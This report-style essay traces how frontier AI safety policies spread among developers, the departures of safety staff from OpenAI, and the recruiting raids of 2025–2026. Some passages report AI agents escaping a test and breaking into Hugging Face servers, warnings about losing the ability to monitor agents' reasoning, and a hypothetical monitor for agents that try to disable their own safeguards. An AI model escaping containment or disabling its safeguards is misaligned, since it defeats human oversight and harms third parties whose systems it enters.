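| Consequence | Stricter safeguards, with a pause if they aren't ready | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | A mitigation plan that considers benefits as well as risks |
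| Growth in effective compute between tests | Fourfold | Twofold | Sixfold |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. A company that doubles its computing power and trains twice as efficiently has increased its effective compute fourfold.

OpenAI scored its models in four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Cyber Daily, a model's highest score in any category became its overall score. A model with three low scores and one high score therefore counted as high-risk, and OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it. OpenAI based release decisions on scores that took safeguards into account.

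Google DeepMind's policy was looser. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. One critic compared the six-page document with its predecessors in a forum post titled *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*.

The companies later revised their lists of dangers in different ways rather than simply copying each other. By the end of 2025, OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a separate category, while Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

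### Whether shared staff caused the likeness

All three companies used effective compute to decide when to test, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added tests every three months. When OpenAI announced the team that would write its policy, it listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the risks, using ARC Evals' term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. These details are specific enough to be good evidence that the policies had common origins, but not that new employees brought them. OpenAI could have learned the term when ARC tested GPT-4, or read it in ARC's published work.

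Hiring alone does not easily explain how these practices spread. Karnofsky, the best-known person to move from the drafting work to a company, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, 16 months after it published its policy. He had advised the company before joining, and Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as working on the design of that policy, so he influenced Anthropic as an outside collaborator before he did as an employee.

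OpenAI's team leader, Aleksander Madry, came from academia rather than from ARC. He was an MIT professor who studied how to make machine learning models reliable. Other OpenAI staff had closer ties to the safety community, including Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper on model evaluation. There is no public account of how much any of them contributed to OpenAI's first policy.

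There is better evidence for Google DeepMind because it later named the people involved. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists Lewis Ho among the people who developed the update, Allan Dafoe among its leaders, and Mary Phuong, Sebastian Farquhar, Iason Gabriel and Vijay Bolina among the contributors. All six were among the ten people from Google DeepMind who co-wrote the May 2023 paper. Legg, who co-wrote the 2017 preference paper, also contributed. Google DeepMind therefore already had people who had worked on the idea with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, and didn't need to hire them from a rival.

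Earlier hiring from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, may still have mattered. Dafoe founded GovAI before he joined DeepMind, and Leung worked there before joining OpenAI. Two of their co-authors on the May 2023 paper were still at GovAI. Companies that recruited from the group gained people who already knew one another and had similar ideas about testing.

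Shared staff therefore most plausibly made collaboration easier. Former colleagues and people from the same research groups discussed the idea, wrote a paper together and then helped develop policies at their own companies. This is close to normative isomorphism but only weak evidence of learning by hiring. Dated drafts would be better evidence if they showed which provisions OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written before they saw Anthropic's policy.

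Governments were also pressing for these policies. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety practices in nine areas. The first area in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as models grow more capable. OpenAI presented its new team as part of its contribution to the summit. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the next summit opened in Seoul, and Dragan and colleagues wrote that the policy followed the "Responsible Capability Scaling" approach.

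However, government pressure and the safety network were not entirely separate causes. METR's September 2023 page cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, that already discussed responsible scaling. People in the network may have helped put the idea on the government's agenda. If so, the government was pressing companies to adopt something their own staff had helped invent.

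### Meta and xAI

If companies needed shared staff to arrive at similar safety policies, those with fewer ties to the safety community should have produced different policies or none. Meta is a better test of this than xAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and none of the authors traced above is known to have worked there. xAI's founders came largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, so it had many ties to other developers but fewer to their safety teams. It still had a link to the safety community through Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI since 2023.

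METR compared the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025, looking for nine common elements such as capability thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting development. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the same companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

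| Company | First policy | METR's common elements, out of nine | Covers AI automating AI research | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | No | 21% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 6 | No | 16% |

Meta published its policy 16 months after Anthropic, but the policy contains all nine elements and scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's. This is strong evidence that a company can produce a standard policy without close ties to the people who designed the standard. But the ranking depends on what the assessors count. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments, and Meta's policy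 describes more explicitly how a disaster could happen, while Google DeepMind's more often uses phrases that leave the decision to the company.

xAI's policy lacks conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. Its score for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, was only 5%, compared with 20% for Meta and 41% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also found that the final version dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft, and that Grok 4, released in between, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. METR still counts xAI as having thresholds, because its final policy uses benchmark scores to judge risk.

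The network may have had more influence on which dangers companies chose to cover. The worry that AI could automate AI research, and so make progress too fast to control, was common in the safety community long before most companies discussed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover this risk. Meta and xAI don't, although xAI does cover loss of control more generally. We would expect this pattern if the idea spread through shared staff. But Amazon and Microsoft also cover it, and both are major investors in first adopters, Amazon in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Business partners could have passed on the idea as easily as employees.

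### Promises and laws

A promise to governments explains the timing of the later policies better than hiring does. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They agreed to publish a safety policy by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its policy that month, and xAI published a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced policies by late 2025, and that more than half of them had done so that year. It is very unlikely that so many companies had a sudden change in staff just before the deadline.

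Four more companies signed this promise later, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still not published a safety policy, including the French developer Mistral. Mistral's founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, so neither signing the promise nor experience at a leading developer was enough to ensure that a company published one.

In October 2023, Meta was one of six companies that published answers to the British request. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored those answers and found that only Anthropic had a published scaling policy at that point. Meta and xAI both took part in the British summit's session on safety testing the following month, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). By the time the two companies wrote their own policies, they could read three published examples and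 METR's first comparison of them, from August 2024.

Laws came too late to shape the companies' first safety policies, but they will make future ones more alike. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a policy and describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. A company that breaks its own policy faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Both the law and the code adopt the basic design of the earlier voluntary policies. From 2026 onwards, similar policies at two companies will therefore be much weaker evidence that their staff share a background.

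### Fast spread of good practice, or one template with shared gaps

On the favourable reading, a small network helped a useful practice spread unusually quickly. None of the five leading AI developers had a frontier safety policy in August 2023, and all of them had one two years later. The policies also led to some action. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biological risks with its ChatGPT agent that July. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic's models would have been easier to misuse without the policy, but he isn't sure the filters were worth the effort.

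On the unfavourable reading, the companies adopted one template and inherited its omissions. All 12 companies scored 10% or less for processes to discover kinds of risk nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. METR's five components could help explain the first gap, because they start from dangerous capabilities that a company has already specified. OpenAI's first policy did include work on "unknown unknowns", though, and the company offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about overlooked misuse. By 2025 its policy included little on the subject.

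A second inherited feature is an exception for competitive pressure. On its 2023 page, METR suggested that a company might continue despite unacceptable risks if its rivals were also continuing and it had exhausted other options, provided it openly admitted that this was unsafe. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies now judge risk relative to competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together. But any company worried about losing customers to a less cautious rival might have written such an exception independently.

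The SaferAI scores help show how much of the weakness is common to all companies. A company that combined the best provision from any of the 12 policies on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic, the highest scorer, fell 66 points short of full marks. It could recover 20 of those points by copying other companies, but no policy earns the other 46. The policies therefore differ more than a single template would imply, although most of the gap is shared.

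Some of those 46 points may reflect the difficulty of the problem. The best provisions for analysing risk add up to only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The best governance provisions, by contrast, add up to 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Companies seem to have copied one another's technical vocabulary more readily than rules that would limit their own managers, which is reason to doubt that the network spreads good practice in general.

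The scores also depend on a particular view of what these policies should be. Siméon Campos, one of the SaferAI authors, had criticised the whole approach from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) collects LessWrong discussions that include his post "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", alongside defences by Christiano, Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger. Campos also helped write the framework behind the 2025 benchmark. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each one, but a low score partly measures distance from the approach Campos preferred. The safety community also produced some of the earliest and most detailed criticism of its own template.

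Relying on a few designers also creates a risk that one person's change of mind will affect several companies. Karnofsky came to think that strict commitments to pause were a mistake, and he led the development of the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. That version no longer commits the company to stop on its own if it can't keep risks low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises two of the company's reasons, that slowing down alone could let less careful developers take the lead, and that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. The second reason applies to any company with a similar policy, whoever works there. Rivals could therefore drop their own commitments to pause because they had found the same flaw, rather than because they were following Anthropic.

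## Departures of safety staff and their gathering at Anthropic, 2023–2026

Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both helped develop training on human preferences, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. They were among the many safety researchers who left OpenAI that year, after its board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The failed dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, backed the decision and soon regretted it. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024), more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days.

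*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats on OpenAI's board. OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean autonomous systems that could do most economically valuable work. One of the three, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy, the safety field's largest donor. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, had already been thinking of leaving and told Goldman there was "no turning back after that".

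More than nine in ten employees signed the letter, but their signatures are poor evidence of what they thought about safety. Some may have trusted Altman, while others may have feared that the company would collapse just before a planned sale of employee shares. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, was among the first to sign. He resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his team. At least one other signatory told Obsolete they had changed their mind after learning more.

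### How many safety staff left in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. By the time Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, Kokotajlo and another safety researcher, William Saunders, had left, and OpenAI had reportedly fired a third, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and Schulman followed in August.

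That month, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, a drop of about 47% that Obsolete later reported as "more than half". Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have learned of many of the later departures from others. His figures also depend on who counts as AGI safety staff. Some former members of the Superalignment team did similar work elsewhere in the company, and other employees worked on the safety of existing products.

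OpenAI also grew from 770 people at the time of the letter to about 1,700 in October 2024. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, AGI safety staff fell from about 3.9% of the company to 0.9%. If none of the original 30 had left, their share would still have fallen to 1.8%. Growth therefore reduced the group's share slightly more than departures did, although the dates of the estimates don't match exactly.

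Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, and described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about AGI risks. He couldn't speak for everyone who left. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the safety community's fears were overblown, so they would probably not have seen a smaller AGI safety group as a sign of carelessness.

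Only some of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded his own company, and Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Schulman joined Anthropic but left in 2025.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, with little government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

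| Employer given in the letter | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

The signatories asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that bar criticism about risks, and stop threatening critics' vested pay or shares;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
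- let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The demand about vested shares came weeks after the press revealed that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit agreements, to take vested equity from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. By then, OpenAI had dropped the practice.

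Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. None listed Meta or xAI, and the only one with a connection to Anthropic was Neel Nanda, who had moved from there to Google DeepMind. This could mean that safety staff at Anthropic were happier, but the organisers may simply have asked people they knew from OpenAI. Four anonymous signatories were still at OpenAI, so some critics had stayed, though outsiders can't tell whether those four later left.

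### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In *Why I Left Anthropic* (Sharma, 2026), he said he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye and hadn't expected so much attention.

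The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she thought advertisers could use what users confide in ChatGPT about their health and relationships to manipulate them. Her objection was much closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers than to Sharma's.

Safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction from Leike, leaving Anthropic that month to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the technology site VKTR reported. The preparedness team tests models for dangerous abilities, so its head could have more influence on OpenAI's practices than several junior researchers.

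OpenAI lost more of its safety leaders later in the year. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in July as the company put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic about OpenAI's culture. Robinson faulted a habit of assuming the company could fix problems as they arose, and wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

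OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but did not specify what he had done wrong (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

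OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that their firing had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company didn't publicly identify the information. Without the disputed messages, outsiders can't judge which account is right. Either way, staff who talk to outside evaluators have reason to be more careful, and the three researchers feared that their former colleagues would stop speaking up.

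The publicity a resignation gets is a poor measure of how many people are leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon had trained models rather than worked on safety, so he shouldn't be counted among departing safety staff.

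### Whether disagreement sorted the two companies

The departures seem to fit Schneider's theory. People who thought OpenAI was careless left, and some joined Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution. This should make the staff within each company more alike.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. Zarkesh (2026), who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, recalled in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company selected altruistic people and that few of them left. While he was still an employee, he called the culture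 a "hive mind", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

Other observations fit the theory less well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's technical staff unusually conscious of the risks, but met people there who expected to muddle through because they were better at operations than their rivals (Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote but stayed at the company. At OpenAI, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers were still raising objections two years after the first wave of departures.

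Not everyone who left did so over safety policy. In an early 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), one participant who had talked to many people who left said that most had found their company unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee wrote in the same discussion that distrust of the leadership had been a significant reason for leaving, but that bad safety policies had not.

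Even a survey of each company's staff before and after the departures would not be enough to confirm the theory. In an imaginary company of 100 people, 40 want AI progress to slow down. Over a year, 20 people leave, including 12 of those 40, and the company hires 20 others, 6 of whom want a slowdown. Another 4 of the original 40 stay but change their minds. The number who want a slowdown falls from 40 to 30.

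If the leavers and recruits had each held the same mix of views as the original staff, 8 people in each group of 20 would have wanted a slowdown. Uneven departures therefore explain 4 of the 10 lost supporters, recruitment explains 2 and changes of mind explain the other 4. Two anonymous surveys would show only the fall from 40 to 30. To separate the causes, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions when they joined, every year afterwards and in their last week, and record whether each person resigned or was dismissed. They would need these records from both OpenAI and Anthropic, because the theory's prediction here is about both.

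The timing of the last survey matters because leaving can change people's views. Zarkesh had some reservations before he left Anthropic, but he wrote that his perspective shifted a surprising amount over the next three months, after hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. If a researcher interviewed only people who had been gone for months, they would look more different from those who stayed than they were when they left.

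### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith explained his views before joining Anthropic in more detail than almost anyone else has. He is a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, and he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try.

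He joined anyway because he thought a leading developer could do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models and sharing credible evidence of danger. He believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic did more good than harm. He also argued that joining could be justified even if this was wrong, because a person can do good work at a company whose overall effect is bad.

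Carlsmith treated the gathering of safety researchers at Anthropic as a real and separate objection. People who work together may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer. They might be more useful at non-profits, in government or at other companies, and one company's failure would affect a large part of the field. He also saw a benefit in having more colleagues with the same focus. He thought the job at Anthropic was notably better than his alternatives, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem.

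Carlsmith also saw that this objection makes it harder to judge Anthropic as a whole. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, but a fair comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If they would have strengthened safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's existence has a larger downside for the field than it appears to.

His reasoning is sensible for one person, but it doesn't solve the collective problem. The hundredth safety researcher to join Anthropic could reason the same way and also be right that the job was the best on offer. Each hire would add a little to the concentration, and no researcher would have a good enough reason to stay away. A funder or a government could change the outcome by making jobs elsewhere better, which individual researchers can't do.

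Carlsmith had negotiated terms on what he could publish. He needed Anthropic's approval for anything he wrote about his work there. He could publish on any other subject, including AI, if he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company, though he would keep its communications staff informally updated. He expected some pressure from colleagues and difficulty finding time to write to limit him as well, and said he would consider losing the freedom to write what he wanted a strong reason to leave. These terms are unusually generous, and Carlsmith was already a well-known writer, so they are weak evidence of what a junior researcher could negotiate. Anthropic once had secret agreements that barred departing employees from criticising it, which Carlsmith thought was bad, but it has since stopped using or enforcing them.

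### Shares and colleagues' beliefs

The sharpest replies to Carlsmith's essay concerned his shares. One reader argued that someone who helps evaluate an AI model should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation suggests that the company should stop. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and that the most money would be at stake in the most important decisions, such as whether to drop out of the race. But he decided to accept the shares for now because he wanted money to donate, support his family and fund his own projects. He said he might give them up later if his role changed.

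An Anthropic employee who owned shares in the company wrote that they rarely thought about the shares' value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee agreed, but thought other things, such as the social environment and the wish to keep a secure, high-status job, caused far more bias than the shares.

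If that is right, refusing shares would solve only the smaller problem. One participant in the discussion concluded that staff should both refuse the shares and have an explicit plan for resisting their colleagues' influence. Carlsmith had a modest plan of this kind. He had published his main views before joining and intended to stay in touch with people who disagreed. He wouldn't promise to reject every argument that moved him closer to his colleagues' views, since some might be correct.

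Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and nearly all of its employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Money doesn't always keep people from leaving. Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Someone whose shares have vested can resign and keep them, but still loses money if public criticism lowers the share price.

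Spreading safety researchers across companies would do little about their financial conflict of interest, because rivals also pay in shares. It would change whose opinions they hear every day, but their new colleagues would have biases too. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives, so people at each company tend to conclude that humanity would be better off if their company won.

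### The case for a few people in every company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, made the best-known case for having some safety staff at every AI developer. He imagined a company in a hurry, whose leaders pay lip service to the danger that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Ten employees take that danger seriously, but they have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little internal influence. Any safeguard they introduce therefore has to use few resources and must not slow down other teams.

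Shlegeris argued that ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially by gathering evidence of dangerous behaviour, introducing simple safeguards and studying how to make the company's models more trustworthy. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods that the ten could adopt easily. If the careless company were also far ahead of its rivals, more responsible companies should perhaps spend more effort on this research than on making their own, less capable models safer.

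This argument favours sending the next researcher to a company with few safety staff. One participant in the discussion made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to introduce reasonable safeguards, so one more person would add much less. Anthropic could still be a good place to do research that other companies might use.

Several readers thought Shlegeris had overestimated what ten people could do. One with experience at Google wrote that almost every useful safeguard affects someone else's work, since even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who built it. The same reader expected the group to get about 0.3% of the computing power rather than 3%, and doubted that ten AGI safety researchers chosen at random would achieve much. Another worried that a company that found its safety staff troublesome would stop hiring such people. Shlegeris's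 defenders replied that a few of the ten would need unusual political skill, and that the group could concentrate on AI systems the company used internally, where changes are easier to make.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described how the gathering of safety staff at Anthropic could also help other companies. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, rivals almost always become more interested in the practice (Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). This is plausible while safety-minded researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them, but such feedback does not help a rival carry out the practice once the people who understand it have gone elsewhere. Zarkesh also doubts that Anthropic can lead by example after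 alienating the people it hopes to influence, IT之家 reported.

### Ten researchers together or two in each of five companies

Suppose five companies have no safety staff and ten researchers are choosing where to work. The researchers want to build a tool that watches a company's AI agents and raises an alarm if one tries to disable its own safeguards. Building the tool takes 20 person-months, and fitting it to each company's systems takes another 2. The work divides perfectly, so ten people do it ten times as fast as one.

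| Arrangement | Companies with the tool | Last of them protected after | Company-months without it in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at one company, which keeps the tool private | 1 | 2.2 months | 50 |
| Two in each company, each pair working alone | 5 | 11 months | 55 |
| Six at one company, which publishes the tool, and one at each of the others | 5 | 5.3 months | 25 |
| Two in each company, building the tool together | 5 | 3 months | 15 |

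The last column adds up how long each company goes without the tool. Over the first year, placing all ten researchers together is slightly better than having five isolated pairs, because each pair spends ten months building the same tool. After about 13 months, the isolated pairs are better, because four companies never get the tool when all the researchers are at one company. People who expect dangerous AI within a year therefore have more reason to favour gathering than people who expect it later.

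This example makes spreading look too easy because it assumes that a single employee can install the tool. Sceptics of Shlegeris's scenario think even ten people would struggle to change how a company works. Two people are much easier to ignore or dismiss. If managers will accept a safeguard only when at least five employees advocate for it, the pairs protect nobody, and only the first arrangement and the six researchers in the third achieve anything.

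The example is also biased against spreading staff across companies. It leaves out the value of having someone inside each company who would notice a problem and warn outsiders, and the chance that five separate teams would find mistakes that ten close colleagues all missed. It also assumes that the five companies start with no safety staff. Anthropic already has many, so adding ten more would speed up its work by far less than the table implies.

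In these figures, sharing the work matters more than where the researchers are employed. Companies are unprotected for at most half as long in the first year under the two arrangements that involve sharing as under the other two. But private cooperation between rivals requires their staff to discuss unfinished work, which companies have commercial and security reasons to restrict. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable when OpenAI dismissed him, and he says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Publishing a finished tool is less risky for employees because their company can review it first. A large team at one company, with a few people at each of the others, may therefore be the more realistic arrangement.

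## Recruiting raids and the legal limits on changing employer, 2025–2026

The leading developers competed for safety researchers, but they competed even harder for people who could make their models more capable. In 2025 and 2026 they raided one another, sometimes hiring several people from the same rival within weeks, and a few offers exceeded $100 million. How soon a recruit could start depended partly on where they worked. Non-compete clauses bar a worker from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. California doesn't enforce them, but British courts often do.

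### Meta's recruitment in mid-2025

Meta began its raid because it was falling behind. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, critics accused it of publishing misleading test results for them, and, unlike its main rivals, it had no model that reasoned through a problem before answering. According to Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg’s memo on Meta’s new superintelligence AI effort* (2025), Zuckerberg tried and failed to buy two start-ups, Perplexity AI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. He then put all of Meta's work on large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub.

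Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025 named 11 other recruits. Going by each person's most recent employer, Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. According to the memo's career summaries, five of the 11 had worked for Google or its sister company Waymo, including two of the seven from OpenAI. The recruit from Anthropic had previously spent 11 years at Meta. Some had therefore already carried experience from one large developer to another before Meta hired them.

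Meta offered some researchers as much as $300 million over four years, often with large cash payments and compensation for shares they gave up by leaving their employers. Zuckerberg visited some candidates at home, occasionally bringing homemade soup. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* repeats these details from The Wall Street Journal and names several later recruits, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI and Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on AI models. Apple didn't try to match Meta's offer to Pang. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that reportedly included $1.5 billion in bonuses, but joined Meta a few months later.

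The best-known figure came from a competitor, Sam Altman, who said in June that Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million (Reuters, *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley*, 2025). Altman had a reason to make Meta's recruits look greedy, and told his own staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Even if all the reported sums are right, they were offered to a few stars and are a poor guide to what most researchers earn.

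WIRED reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes several such quick exits from Meta, some of them to OpenAI. xAI also hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, and Microsoft took more than 20 from Google.

### Returns to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab

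Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. That July she raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation.

In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, three members of the founding team of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. Murati reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI didn't share Murati's concerns about him.

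Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest reasons why new laboratories lose staff. They can't pay many people millions in cash, their shares are riskier than those of established companies, and they may struggle to get enough chips. Thinking Machines had also released only one product. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff thought money mattered most, and suspected that Simo also wanted to make it harder for Murati to raise more. This is a guess about a competitor's motives, though investors do dislike seeing founders leave.

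Lilian Weng resigned in July 2026, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve their successors.

### Departures from Google DeepMind in 2026

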